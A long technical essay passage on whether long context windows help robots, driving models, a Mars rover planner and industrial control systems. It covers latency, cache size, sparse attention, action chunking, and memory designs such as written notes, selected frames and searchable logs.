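A robot has to carry its computer or depend on a network. *Introducing NVIDIA Jetson Thor, the Ultimate Platform for Physical AI* (Maheshwari, 2025) describes a computer for humanoid robots that has 128 GB of memory and can read it at 273 GB per second. M3's cache for a million tokens would nearly fill that memory, and its weights would not fit at all, since they take 214 GB even at 4 bits each. Responses would also be slow, because a model with full attention reads its whole cache for every token it writes. With a 123 GB cache, each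 token would take 0.45 seconds, and a 40-token command would take 18 seconds.

Smaller models do run on this computer. Maheshwari reports 226 output tokens a second for Qwen3-30B-A3B, but with inputs of only 2,048 tokens, equal to eight detailed frames. Newer robot computers don't always have more memory. NVIDIA plans to sell a cheaper version of this one with 32 GB in early 2027, and mentions high memory prices as a reason to switch to it.

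Designers can make the cache far smaller. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports a cache about 2% the size of a common design's at a million tokens. Its successor shares cached results between layers and stores them at 4-bit precision. According to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the main part of the cache then takes 890 bytes per token, or 0.9 GB for a million. That model has 552 billion weights, so it won't run on a robot either. But a small model with the same kind of cache could hold a million tokens on board, so cache memory isn't a fundamental obstacle.

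### What happens while the machine waits

In the tests by Berman and colleagues, general-purpose models made less than one decision every two seconds, far below the 83 a second that a legged robot needs. In the researchers' logs, turns with only text mostly took 2 to 8 seconds, and one or two images usually raised this to 5 to 15 seconds. With high reasoning, Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 typically took 15 to 60 seconds, and sometimes up to three minutes.

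| Delay | Typical of | Car at 50 km/h travels | Arm at 25 cm/s travels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.012 seconds | One decision at 83 a second | 17 cm | 3 mm |
| 0.1 seconds | A fast VLA | 1.4 m | 2.5 cm |
| 5–15 seconds | General-purpose model with images | 69–208 m | 1.3–3.8 m |
| 15–60 seconds | The same with high reasoning | 208–833 m | 3.8–15 m |

Balancing leaves the least time to respond. If a robot is modeled as a one-meter pole with all its weight at the top, any lean grows about 2.7-fold every third of a second. A lean of a tenth of a degree therefore becomes a fall in about two seconds, before most of these models would have answered once. An arm bolted to a table can just stop, so Berman and colleagues didn't pause the simulation for the arm tests.

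These are rough figures from shared servers, and they don't show how much of the delay came from long contexts. Reasoning clearly caused a lot of the delay. It made little difference to most of the robot scores, though Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.4 gained from it on some tasks. Turning reasoning off is therefore an easy way to save time on a short job, but self-conditioning may return on a long one.

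### Computing the next motion during the current one

A VLA can hide a short delay by planning ahead. π0.5 outputs chunks of 50 actions and the robot carries out 50 a second, so each chunk covers one second. In tests reported in *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (Black, Galliker and Levine, 2025), computing a chunk took 76 milliseconds, enough time for the robot to carry out nearly four actions. A robot that stops to compute will therefore pause visibly between chunks. *Real-Time Robot Execution with Masked Action Chunking* (2026) calls it practically unattainable for a policy to finish computing within a single timestep.

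The obvious fix is to compute the next chunk while the robot carries out the current one, but the two may not fit together. The old chunk might take the arm over an obstacle and the new one under it, and switching halfway makes the arm jerk. Black and colleagues' method, real-time chunking, works like software that fills in a missing part of a photograph:

1. The system estimates how many actions the robot will carry out before the new chunk is ready. Call this number d.
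2. It fixes the first d actions of the new chunk to match the old one, because the robot will have carried those out anyway.
3. It generates the rest from the latest observation, with a pull toward the old plan that fades to nothing by the end of the old chunk.

Real-time chunking needs no retraining, though it raises the computing time to 97 milliseconds. The researchers compared it with other methods in 480 runs across six tasks on a real two-armed robot, including lighting a candle with a match. When they added 100 or 200 milliseconds of delay, the robot did as well as before with real-time chunking, but got steadily slower when it paused between chunks. Two methods that averaged old and new chunks shook the arms so much that they triggered the safety stop.

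The remaining limit is a matter of arithmetic. If H is the length of a chunk and s is the number of actions between the start of one computation and the next, the method requires

d ≤ s ≤ H − d

Both conditions can hold only if the delay d is at most half the chunk length H. For π0.5, the delay can be up to half a second. A model that takes five seconds would need chunks at least ten seconds long, and the robot would follow a plan based on a scene that may have changed.

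A longer history takes up more of this half second. Black and colleagues cite a prefill time of 46 milliseconds for π0, the predecessor of π0.5, on a desktop graphics card with only the current observation as input. If prefill time grew in proportion to the input, ten times as much input would take 460 milliseconds, almost the entire half second.

Even within the limit, the robot reacts late. If someone reaches into the scene just after the robot has taken an observation, the robot can't respond until it has taken another and computed a new chunk of actions from it. With a delay of 16 actions, about the longest in these tests, the wait is at least 0.64 seconds. *Real-Time Execution with Autoregressive Policies* (2026) makes the general point that continuous actions hide the delay but don't guarantee quick reactions or success.

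The delay is also hard to predict. *World Action Models in Real Time* (2026) attributes this to variation in the network, processor scheduling and the command queue. Real-time chunking uses the longest recent delay as its estimate of the next one, which works unless the next delay is much longer.

### Reusing what the model has already read

Suppose a planner makes a decision every ten seconds for an hour and adds ten detailed frames to its context each time. The frames total 0.93 million tokens. If the model reprocesses its whole context at every decision, it handles 168 million tokens over the hour.

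Reusing the cache between requests avoids nearly all of this. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* reports that its model activates 8 billion weights per token during prefill, which means about 16 billion operations. At the peak speed of the robot computer described above, a model that size would need at least 15 seconds to read a million tokens, but only about 4 milliseconds to read one new frame of 258 tokens. Both figures leave out attention and assume perfect use of the hardware, so real times would be longer.

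The saving depends on how the harness arranges the context. Each stored key and value was computed from the tokens before it, so a change near the beginning invalidates everything stored after it. A harness should therefore leave the instructions and the log unchanged and add new observations at the end. This conflicts with the advice to delete old turns that confuse the model, because after every deletion the model must recompute the keys and values for what follows. Compaction has the same effect. The practical compromise is to delete many turns at once, while the machine is standing still.

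A server may also discard the cache between requests. The next decision would then take many times longer than the last, and real-time chunking can't compensate for such an unexpected delay.

### Reading only part of the context

Sparse attention reduces the remaining computation. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* describes the version that Lai, Xu and colleagues (2026) developed for M3. A small index scores all the earlier tokens, groups them into blocks of 128, and gives each block the score of its highest-scoring token. The layer then applies ordinary attention to the newest block and the 15 others with the highest scores, 2,048 tokens in all.

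At a million tokens, this cuts the computation for attention by a factor of 28.4. The measured speedups were smaller, 14.2 times for prefill and 7.6 times for decoding, because selecting and collecting the blocks takes time. MiniMax states that M3 needs one-twentieth as much computation per token as the company's previous model at that length, with prefill more than 9 times faster and decoding more than 15 times faster. Those figures compare two different models, so they need not match the paper's.

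The index still scores every earlier token, so its work grows with the square of the input length, as full attention's does. The saving can therefore never exceed a factor of 32. By the paper's formula, the index accounts for about 89% of the attention computation that remains at a million tokens.

The sparse model appears to lose little accuracy. On two sets of tests with 128,000 tokens, it scored 45.9 and 72.1, compared with 46.5 and 72.0 for the same model with full attention. Lai and colleagues acknowledge a remaining gap in finding information in long inputs. In a controller, the index might skip the block containing the one rule that matters. Each layer selects blocks separately, which makes it less likely that every layer misses the rule, but overall scores like these wouldn't reveal a rare complete miss.

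Robots may also get smaller speedups than those measured for prefill. *CompactAttention* (2026) tested attention that skips 90% of the blocks, which should ideally make it ten times faster. The speedup was much closer to tenfold when the model read 64,000 tokens at once than when it added 1,024 new tokens to a context of that length. A robot that sends one new image at a time is in the second situation. Decoding is less of a problem. For *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, going from 4,000 to a million tokens of context increases the computation for each output token by only a quarter.

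### Where a long context is fast enough

None of this helps with balance or motor control, where the time allowed is a few milliseconds and the recent sensor readings are enough.

A vision-language-action model (VLA) has perhaps a few hundred milliseconds to compute its next actions. Real-time chunking makes that delay tolerable, but the policy can't read anything close to a million tokens in that time. A minute of video, as in *SimpleMemVLA*, is more realistic. For longer histories, a fixed-size memory such as RoboTTT's is the better choice for a VLA, because the computation per step doesn't grow with the length of the history.

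Only a planner with several seconds per decision can use a very long context. Reusing the cache helps it most, and sparse attention makes the longest contexts practical. With both, the planner probably spends more time reasoning and writing its answer than reading the newest observations.

A slow planner can direct a fast policy only if its commands stay valid for longer than they take to produce. "Put the mug in the sink" is still a good command ten seconds later, unless someone has moved the mug, but "Move two centimeters to the left" probably isn't. The planner also has to pass on relevant information from its context before the policy needs it. If the arm is about to swing toward a jug that is recorded only in the planner's context, a warning that takes five seconds to write will come too late to prevent a collision.

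## Can summaries, maps or outside memory replace a long window?

A robot can work without fifteen minutes of video in its context if a smaller record holds the facts it needs. The most complete attempt to build such a record for a real robot is MEM, which the company Physical Intelligence published in March 2026. The company considers it infeasible to keep every observation in context over minutes or hours. That view is reasonable for a policy with a few hundred milliseconds per decision, but less so for a slow planner that reuses its cache.

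### Written notes and a minute of video

MEM has two policies, each with its own kind of memory:

high-level policy: goal + current images + old notes → next instruction + new notes

low-level policy: goal + next instruction + last K frames → action chunk

The notes are a few sentences of plain text. In an example from Torne and colleagues, the notes record that the robot placed a plate in the cabinet and moved to the counter. When the robot picks up a bowl, the high-level policy rewrites the notes to include that. The policy learned from examples what to keep. To make these examples, the team gave a language model the list of instructions from each recorded run, marked to show which had succeeded, and asked it to summarize only what still mattered for the rest of the task.

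The low-level policy's memory is video, which is expensive to process. The vision encoder cuts each frame into n patches. If attention compared every patch with every other patch in all K frames, the work would grow as n²K². MEM's encoder compares each patch with the others in its own frame, which takes Kn² comparisons. In every fourth layer, it also compares the patch with the patches at the same position in earlier frames, which adds nK². The cost falls from

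O(n²K²) to O(Kn² + nK²)

With 1,000 patches and 18 frames, this reduces the number of comparisons from 324 million to about 18 million. The encoder then discards the patches from past frames and passes on only the current frame's patches, which by then contain information about the earlier frames. The rest of the model therefore reads no more image tokens than it would without memory. Torne and colleagues first trained the system on six frames, one second apart, and later extended this to up to 18 frames covering 54 seconds.

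### Fifteen minutes in a kitchen

The researchers tested MEM on two long jobs. In one, the robot fetched the ingredients and cookware for a recipe. It had trained on 42 recipes, and the test used five of them in kitchens it had never been in. In the other, it cleaned a kitchen by wiping the counter, putting food in the fridge and washing dishes with soap. The jobs required up to 15 minutes of memory. Each policy had ten runs per recipe and ten cleaning runs, and earned a point for each item or subtask.

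The same model without memory struggled at both jobs, and MEM did much better. Torne and colleagues found that removing either memory alone hurt performance. Without the video, the robot could lose track of how long it had been washing a plate and keep washing it indefinitely. Removing the notes meant it had no record of which steps it had finished or which doors it had left open.

These tasks require a lot of dexterity but little long-term memory. The instructions listed every item and where to find it, so the notes mostly had to record what the robot had done. The trials show that a few sentences can hold that record for 15 minutes, but not whether such notes would preserve a fact the robot came across by chance.

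A smaller study of a similar design had less clear results. In *Explicit Language Memory for Long-Horizon Planning in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Xu, Li and Ye (2026) added written notes to π0.5. When a simulated robot sorted one package, the average success rate per stage rose from 41.7% to 63.9%. But part of that gain came in the first stage, when the robot had nothing to remember yet. Success in the last three stages didn't change, so the added planner may have helped more than its notes did. The notes look more useful in a longer task with four packages. The robot never placed a third package correctly without them, and with them it placed all four in 12.5% of runs.

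### Why keeping every instruction did worse

In another version of MEM, the high-level policy received a plain list of its past instructions instead of the summary. This list contained more information, but the robot did significantly worse with it.

Torne and colleagues attribute this to failed attempts. The people who recorded the demonstrations rarely failed, so nearly every instruction appeared once in training, with "pick up bowl" followed by "place bowl in cabinet". A deployed robot may miss the bowl three times, and its list then contains "pick up bowl" three times in a row, which almost never happened in training. A MEM summary stays the same until the robot has the bowl, no matter how many times it misses.

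This explanation applies the coverage argument from the work on key frames to text. It is convincing, but the team didn't test it directly, for example by deleting the repeats from the list.

Compression also discards information about what went wrong. MEM avoids this for recent failures by keeping them in the video. The team trained it on human corrections with the failed attempt still in view, and it learned to lower its grip after missing a chopstick or to try the other side of a fridge door. A version without memory learned much less from the same corrections. But after about a minute, the failure is gone from the video and probably from the notes too. Torne and colleagues list repeatedly failed subtasks among the things a robot should remember for a long time.

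### Keeping selected frames

Some details are hard to put into words, such as exactly where a cup stood. One alternative is to keep a few past images. In *MemER*, the high-level policy receives the last eight frames, which cover four seconds, and up to eight older frames that it selected. About once a second, it nominates frames to keep. When it nominates several that are close together in time, the system keeps the middle one.

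The table shows results for two tasks on a real arm, with 20 runs each. The robot had to find three objects per run in one task and add exact numbers of scoops in the other.

| What the high-level policy received | Objects found, of 60 | Scoops too many or too few |
|---|---|---|
| Current frame | 32 | 61 |
| Last 4 seconds | 38 | 26 |
| Last 16 seconds | 47 | 12 |
| Last 4 seconds and its past instructions as text | 40 | 10 |
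| Last 4 seconds and selected frames | 59 | 1 |
| All three: recent frames, selected frames and text | 59 | 13 |

When a person gave the instructions in place of the high-level policy, the robot found 58 objects and made no scoop errors, which was no better than with the selected frames. It did worse with sixteen seconds of plain video, which already took a full second to process.

Adding text to the selected frames made the counting worse. This is consistent with MEM, because the text was a list of past instructions, the form that also failed in MEM's tests. The policy relied too much on the latest instruction in the list, even when a retry had made it misleading. The result is evidence against keeping a log of commands, but it doesn't show that a summary of what happened would fail.

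*MomentMem* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents nine simulated tasks that depend on details a short text would probably omit. In one, a detector briefly changes color over certain spots on a table, and the robot must later put a block of the right color on each. The paper's system uses a small vision-language model to decide whether to store the current frame. The system succeeded in 49.9% of runs on average, compared with 18.2% for the best alternative and 7.0% for π0.5 without memory. On the detector task, it reached 93%, while no other policy got above 1%.

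On three tasks that required matching patterns, the system had no advantage. In one of them, it succeeded 32% of the time, no better than picking one of the three boxes at random. An analysis of the network found that it could identify each pattern but mostly couldn't tell which two matched, so storing the frames didn't help. On two tasks with a real robot arm, the system succeeded in 31 of 60 trials, compared with 16 for the best alternative.

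The choice of frames also matters. In recorded runs, the trained selector captured 95.8% of the key moments, while GPT-6 Astra, without extra training, captured 69.5%. If a task has four key moments and misses are independent, the trained selector would capture all four 84% of the time and Astra 23%. A person or a simulator has to mark the key moments for training, but five marked demonstrations were enough to adapt the selector to a new task.

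Zhao and colleagues also found that the selector needed training with its own imperfect memory. When they trained it only on histories in which every earlier choice was right, average success fell to 19.0%. As with MEM's list of instructions, these training histories didn't resemble the ones the system encountered in use.

Selecting frames also takes a lot of computation. Dai and colleagues estimate that MemER needs nearly five times as much as π0.5 alone, and that their own design with written sub-goals needs about three times as much. Running the larger model less often would reduce both. MemER also has no way to delete a frame, which could become a problem over hours of operation.

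On a real robot arm, as in simulation, text worked better for counting and images worked better for copying movements. The arm succeeded in 9 of 10 trials of a counting task with written sub-goals, and in 6 with past frames. When it had to copy a drawn pattern, it succeeded in 8 of 10 trials with past frames and in 2 with written sub-goals. In simulation, the success rate with written sub-goals rose from 32.7% to 84.1% when the simulator supplied the correct next step and its coordinates, so text can evidently convey most of what the arm needs if the model writes the right sub-goals.

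### A written state of the world

Notes like MEM's describe what the robot has done, but a system can instead record the current state of the world, with one entry for each object. *Statler* (Yoneda, Fang and colleagues, 2023) is an early example that uses two copies of a language model. One copy reads the recorded state and the user's request, then writes code to move the robot. The other updates the state after each action.

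In one set of tests, the robot couldn't see whether blocks were clean or dirty. A clean block became dirty when it touched a dirty one, and a disinfector cleaned any block placed inside it. The robot had to carry out 5 to 16 requests in a row. It completed 40% of these sequences with the written state, and none when the model had only the past requests and code. On two other sets of tests, it completed 50% and 55% with the written state, and again none without it.

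The method works because the model has to figure out only one change at a time. Yoneda and colleagues also had a version of GPT-3 play the game of cups and balls, and writing down the state after every swap helped more as the number of swaps grew. Current models are far stronger but still lose track of cups in long texts, so the idea remains relevant.

A wrong entry in the record is dangerous because it looks just like a right one. Statler sometimes made up a block's location, or whether it was clean, when it had not been given that information. It could also mark the bottom block of a stack as dirty whether or not the block on top was dirty. And it updated the state from the command without checking that the arm had carried it out, so if the arm dropped a block on the way, the record would still show the block at its destination.

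### Maps and searchable logs

A map is a written state that records places. The office robot described earlier used a map to reach the places its language model chose. The map's size depends on the building, not on how long the robot has worked. If each square is 5 centimeters wide, a map of that 836-square-meter office has about 334,000 squares, and the language model never has to read them.

Maps suit navigation because walls stay where they are. *MemER* points out that they are hard to use in manipulation, where the robot keeps changing the scene. A map's entry for a kitchen counter can stay correct for months, but its entry for a mug is wrong as soon as someone picks the mug up. Maps also leave out the order of events, so they can't show whether the robot has already wiped the counter.

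With a searchable log, nobody has to decide in advance what to keep. The harness saves every frame, reading and command outside the context, with its time and place, and the model retrieves what it needs. If the owner asks where the spare key went, the model can search for frames that show a key and load only those. But this works only if something prompts the model to search and the search finds the right records. If nothing in the robot's context suggests that a shelf is loose, the model won't search for the moment when the shelf wobbled.

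### Treating the record as data

A more flexible kind of search lets the model write programs. In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) store the whole input as a variable in a Python session. The model first receives only a description of the input, such as its length and a short sample. It then writes code to search the text or cut it into pieces, and the code can call another language model on each piece. The results go into new variables, so they don't fill the context either.

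The researchers tested this with GPT-5, which had a window of 272,000 tokens. The scores are out of 100.

| Task | Input in tokens | GPT-5 alone | With repeated summaries | Record as data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer questions from 1,000 documents | 6–11 million | 0 (doesn't fit) | 70.5 | 91.3 |
| Label and count nearly every entry | 131,000 | 44.0 | 46.0 | 56.0 |
| Find all pairs of entries that meet a condition | 32,000 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 58.0 |

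In the bottom row, GPT-5 failed almost completely even though its window held the whole input with plenty of room left, so a larger window would not have helped. A robot would face the same kind of problem if someone asked which of its tools had ever failed on the same object.

The comparison with summaries is less fair because the summaries were written by a much smaller model, GPT-5 nano, to save money. A stronger model might have narrowed the gap. On the task in the top row, a coding agent that simply had the documents in a file scored 94.0, so most of the benefit there seems to come from keeping the record outside the context. The calls to other models matter more when the answer depends on nearly every entry.

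For a robot, the main drawback is unpredictability. The typical run was cheaper than giving GPT-5 the whole input, but some runs cost far more because the model struggled to find an answer. Zhang and colleagues report that running times also varied widely, so a planner could search this way while the machine is standing still, but not while an arm is moving. Code also works best on logs with a consistent format. For video, the program would have to send the frames to a vision model, which might misread them.

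### Models that edit their own context

In most harnesses, software controls when compaction happens. In *Letting Models Manage Their Own Context*, a November 2026 report from NVIDIA, Devoto, Vem and colleagues gave that control to the models. A model could replace any stretch of its history with a summary it wrote. The harness archived the originals, and the model could reopen any of them by label. In the comparison, the harness summarized the history when the context was 80% full, but kept the initial instructions and the ten newest events word for word.

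The main test had 90 questions about US federal finances, which the models answered by searching a large collection of documents. With a limit of 32,000 tokens, GPT-6.1 Sol answered 21% of them correctly when the harness managed the context and 56% when the model did. The gap of about 30 questions is far too large to be luck. But the rule about the ten newest events may have put the harness at a disadvantage, since a few long documents could take up much of such a small context.

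These results are about documents, not robots. A document's text is the same when the model reopens it, but an archived image of a kitchen may be out of date. The model also had no time limit for tidying its context. Devoto and colleagues used small limits to imitate longer jobs, and they acknowledge that this doesn't capture everything about them.

The gains shrank as the context limit rose, and on machine-learning tasks they were small and appeared only at the tightest limits. In these tests, a longer window and better editing could partly substitute for each other. The original text is worth keeping while there is room, because editing too early lowered scores. Without an instruction to wait until the context was 85% full, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro began summarizing while much of it was still free. At limits of 128,000 tokens and above, they scored about 8 points lower than when the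 harness managed the context.

Models also varied in their ability to edit their context. Claude Opus 5.5 did so in only 4% of tasks, and usually gave its final answer when the harness warned that space was running out. GPT-6.1 Sol typically cut its context to about a quarter of its size, and reopened archived material after 19% of its edits. If the summary had been the only copy, that material would have been partly or entirely lost.

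Like any change to earlier context, each edit invalidates part of the cache. Reusing the stored results for the unchanged text after the edit saved 4% to 15% of the prefill work per request, with no measurable loss of accuracy in tests on one open-weight model. *Context Language Models* (2026) explains that this reuse is approximate, because the model computed those results from the unedited context.

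### A fridge door left open

The designs differ in what they keep and in what they cost.

| Design | What it keeps | What it loses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes and recent video | Finished steps, the last minute in detail | Older details, most failed attempts | A second policy to write the notes |
| Selected frames | Exact appearance at chosen moments | Everything between those moments | Training a selector and running it constantly |
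| Written world state | The current state of listed objects | How they got that way, anything unlisted | An update after every action |
| Map | The layout of a place | The order of events, recent changes | Keeping it up to date |
| Searchable log | Everything recorded | Nothing, but the model has to ask | Extra steps and unpredictable delays |
| Self-edited context | Recent events, summaries, an archive | Archived details, until the model reopens them | Processing part of the context again |

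Suppose a robot cleans a kitchen for an hour, and written notes are its only record of what it has done and seen. It puts the milk away and pushes the fridge door, which swings back and stays slightly open. Because the arm has finished its motion, the high-level policy writes that the milk is in the fridge and the door is closed. Each new version of the notes starts from the last one, so the mistake stays in them, and the robot has no reason to go back and look. Later the owner asks whether there is any butter left. The butter was in view while the door was open, but the notes mention only the milk, so the robot can't answer from them.

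If the robot instead keeps all its video, at one detailed frame a second, the hour nearly fills a million-token window. The video contains both facts, but the robot has used the fridge a dozen times, and the door appears in 300 frames. Only the last two show it standing open as the robot turns away. If all 300 seem equally relevant to the model, those two get less than 1% of the attention that the frames share. The model could easily conclude from the other times that the door is closed. It might also never consider whether the door is open, because nothing in its current view concerns the fridge.

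A better record can solve the door problem. If the system had checked the camera image before writing "closed", one correct line would have been enough. Xu and colleagues designed their notes to change only when the current observation supports the change. Similar checks made a large difference to the readable record that Zhong and colleagues built. A readable record also lets a person find and correct a wrong entry, which is much harder with an hour of video.

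No such check would have preserved the detail about the butter, because nobody knew it would matter. The robot can answer that question only from the images, but it doesn't have to keep them in context all day. They can stay on disk until the owner asks, provided the robot can find the right ones and takes into account that someone may have opened the fridge since they were taken.

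## What does this mean for vehicles and industrial equipment?

Driving systems built on language models usually act on two seconds of video or less. In industrial plants, language models are mostly used for business tasks, and official guidance advises against letting them make safety decisions. A longer memory could help in both settings, since a parked van can hide a pedestrian for half a minute and a technician can leave a safety device switched off for a week. But mistakes by these machines can kill people, so their developers have to show that dangerous failures are extremely rare, and 50 or 100 trials are too few to show that.

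### What a driving model reads

In *EMMA* (2024), Hwang, Xu and colleagues at the robotaxi company Waymo retrained a small version of Google's Gemini to plan a car's path. The model receives video from cameras around the car, along with a route command such as "turn left" and the car's recent positions, both as text. It outputs the positions the car should pass through next, also as text, and other software turns them into steering and acceleration. In one example, the input lists ten positions from about the last two seconds, during which the car moved four meters. The output lists 25 positions for the next five seconds, ending 32 meters ahead.

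The planning tests gave EMMA one or two seconds of history, and the model could process at most four frames. Hwang and colleagues call this a limitation because they think driving requires long-term memory.

Their tests could hardly have shown a benefit from a longer memory, though. In nuScenes, a public set of driving recordings, each scene lasts 20 seconds, and the model has to predict the next three seconds from the last two. EMMA's average error was 0.32 meters, compared with 0.35 meters for Ego-MLP, a small network that uses the car's own motion and no images. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that a system can solve many of these scenes by continuing the car's past motion, which is also what a copycat policy does. Waymo's own training scenarios were 30 seconds long, so the model could not have learned from them to use a road sign from two minutes earlier.

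NVIDIA's Alpamayo models add written reasoning. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes a model that takes in camera images and the car's recent motion, writes a short explanation of what caused its decision, and plans a path for the next 6.4 seconds. According to *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026), the part that produces the path attends to the KV cache for everything the model has read and written. Anything in the context can therefore affect the car's path directly, whereas the arm's policy in the kitchen example received only the planner's latest command. A longer history could therefore be more useful in Alpamayo than in the kitchen system.

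Sources differ on how much past video Alpamayo-R1 receives. *Training Cars to Reason* gives two seconds from each of four cameras, while WiredWisdom, a technical blog, gives four frames at ten per second, or 0.4 seconds. The newest model, from August 2026, has 32 billion weights in the part that reads and reasons, according to NVIDIA's *Alpamayo2 Super* (2026), compared with 8.2 billion in NVIDIA's *Alpamayo 1.5 10B* (2026).

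| System | Past images | Length of planned path |
|---|---|---|
| EMMA (2024) | Up to 4 frames, with 1–2 seconds of history | 3–5 seconds in the reported results |
| Alpamayo-R1 (2025) | 0.4 or 2 seconds, depending on the source | 6.4 seconds |
| Alpamayo 2 Super (2026) | 4 frames per camera | 6.4 seconds |

The last row comes from DataNorth's *NVIDIA releases Alpamayo 2 Super for autonomous driving*, which describes the public example settings but doesn't give the time between frames. The settings used in a car may differ. A commentator quoted in *NVIDIA Releases Open Reasoning Model for Autonomous Vehicles* expects the large model to be used to train a smaller one that does the driving. Still, the number of past frames apparently hasn't increased as the models have grown.

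### Why the history is so short

One reason is that images take up many tokens. Alpamayo-R1 turns an image of 448 by 280 pixels into 160 tokens, so one set of images from seven cameras takes 1,120. At ten sets a second, a minute of history would take 672,000 tokens, and the car needs a new plan several times a second. Even a version of EMMA optimized for speed produced only three plans a second, and a car moving at 50 km/h travels 4.6 meters between plans at that rate.

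Better compression could make it practical to keep a minute of history in context. *Alpamayo-R1* describes one encoder that uses 288 tokens for each moment, regardless of the number of cameras. Another compresses several moments together and uses up to 20 times fewer tokens than the standard method, with driving scores that stay the same or improve. At that maximum compression, a minute of history sampled once a second would take about 3,400 tokens. The driving scores don't show whether such an encoder would preserve a small detail, such as a child's feet visible under a van, for a whole minute.

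Causal confusion can come from too little history as well as too much. The Alpamayo team wants each written explanation to cite only evidence from the history the model can see. This is sensible, because an explanation that refers to later events would teach the model false causes. But suppose a driver slows down because a child ran behind a parked van five seconds ago. If the model sees only the last two seconds, the true reason is missing from its input, and it may learn to associate slowing down with something else in the picture, such as the van's color.

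### Memory for seconds, minutes and months

A car needs a few seconds of history to estimate motion. Two images half a second apart can show how fast a cyclist is moving, but images from a minute earlier add little, because the cyclist may have sped up or turned since.

The car needs to keep a record of the child behind the van, but it may not need a longer video to do so. A tracking program can store where and when the child disappeared. A child walking at up to 1.5 meters a second could be anywhere within 15 meters of that spot after ten seconds, and replaying the old video can't narrow this down much. One line of text is enough to warn the car that a child may step out. A diversion can also be handled without a longer video. EMMA already gets its route commands from navigation software, which could keep a closed road on record for as long as the closure lasts.

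Some useful facts about a road stay true for months, such as where a lane ends behind a bend or which school gate gets busy at three o'clock. Cars can store these facts in a shared map. EMMA works without a detailed map, which makes it easier to use in new places, but it has no record of a street it drove down yesterday unless another part of the system keeps one.

The driving experiments described earlier varied the history by only a few frames and had conflicting results on whether more helped, so they don't show how much a minute of video would help. A better test would hide a pedestrian for 5, 20 or 60 seconds before they step out. It could compare the same model given two seconds of video, a minute of video, or two seconds of video and a written list of people who have gone out of view. If the list worked as well as the minute of video, there would be little reason to use the longer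 context.

### Claude's route on Mars

Planning a rover's route is a nearly ideal job for a slow model with a large context. In December 2025, Claude planned two drives for NASA's Perseverance rover, the first AI-planned drives on another world. A signal takes about 20 minutes to reach Mars, so nobody can steer the rover live. Human planners normally send it a series of waypoints, and the rover can steer around obstacles between them.

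NASA JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) reports that the rover drove 210 meters on December 8 and 246 meters on December 10. The second drive took two and a half hours, averaging less than 3 centimeters a second.

Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* describes how Claude planned the route. JPL's engineers gave it data and lessons from years of driving the rover. Claude then studied images taken from orbit, built a path from ten-meter segments, and critiqued and revised it. It wrote the commands in the rover's programming language. The engineers checked more than 500,000 variables in a simulation, made small changes and sent the commands to Mars.

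This job was easier than steering a car because Claude didn't have to answer within seconds, the rocks stayed in place, and the engineers could reject a bad plan before the rover moved. The context held reference material and terrain data rather than a growing log of Claude's own actions, so Claude had little to keep track of.

Anthropic states that Claude needed this background before it could plan well, which is some evidence for a large context. But neither Anthropic nor NASA JPL reports a comparison with less material, so outsiders can't tell how much of it mattered. At least one of the engineers' changes was needed because Claude had not seen photos taken from the ground, which gave a clearer view of sand ripples beside a narrow corridor. A larger context window would have helped there only if someone had put the photos in it. NASA JPL, however, states that the AI used the same imagery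 and data as human planners, which doesn't quite fit this account.

### Language models in industrial plants

Operational technology is the equipment and software that monitor and control physical processes, such as a water plant's pumps or a factory's production line. In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies from seven countries published the guidance *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which sorts typical uses of AI by their distance from the physical process.

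| Level | What is there | Typical use of AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors, motors, valves | Supplying data to train models |
| 1 | Local controllers | Small models that detect anomalies or help maintain a safe state |
| 2 | Control systems for one process or line | Finding early signs of equipment trouble |
| 3 | Systems for the whole site | Predicting maintenance, giving operators recommendations |
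| 4–5 | Business networks | Language models and agents that improve workflows and analyze data |

Most AI at levels 0 to 3 consists of narrow predictive models. Language models typically work at levels 4 and 5, possibly on data exported from the plant.

According to the guidance, language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology, because they may not be reliable enough and can invent plausible but false information. The guidance doesn't rule out every other use near a machine, but CISA advises plant owners to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, test systems away from production first, and make sure every process can fall back to conventional automation or manual control. CISA also warns that AI may respond too slowly, which matters more when it takes an active part in control.

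The guidance is voluntary advice, not experimental evidence. Its worked example, an AI system meant to predict generator failures 30 days ahead, is fictional. It doesn't cover how much history to give a model. The right amount depends on whether the model advises people, writes control code or changes settings itself.

### Advising, writing code and acting

A long context window is most useful when the model advises operators. Suppose a plant records 300 alarms a day at 25 tokens each. A month of alarms takes up 225,000 tokens, and a 400-page manual adds 200,000 to 270,000. Both fit easily in a million-token window, whereas raw readings from 1,000 sensors would fill it in about two hours. If a pump shuts down, the model could connect the shutdown to an oil-pressure warning from three weeks earlier and point the operator to the right page of the manual.

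The same model may be much less reliable if the operator asks which safety devices are switched off right now, because it has to track each device's state through the whole log. The plant's control system should keep the current list, and the harness can put that list in the context. The operator should also be able to check the model's answers against the gauges, since the model may invent a reading.

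A model can also write programs for a programmable logic controller, a small industrial computer that runs a machine or a production line. A long context can hold the existing code, the wiring list and the equipment manuals, so the model is less likely to contradict them. As with the rover, people can check the program before any equipment moves. CISA notes that virtual controllers can speed up testing when the physical effects don't matter. Such a test catches a missing safety check only if it includes a situation where the check is needed.

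Direct control by a model is most plausible where the process is slow. Suppose a model adjusts a building's heating every 15 minutes and reads 50 sensors each time, at 8 tokens a reading. This adds 38,400 tokens a day, so a million-token window holds 26 days of readings. A room takes far longer to cool down than the model takes to answer, and ordinary thermostats can keep the temperature within limits if the model fails. But a conventional controller may need only a few numbers, such as how fast the building loses heat. A fair trial would compare a conventional controller, the model with 26 days of readings, and the model with one day of readings.

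Running a power grid involves work at both speeds. A model with a long context could help plan tomorrow's maintenance. But when a power line short-circuits, protective equipment has to disconnect it in a fraction of a second, which is too little time for a language model to read even a short log.

### How rarely a safety function may fail

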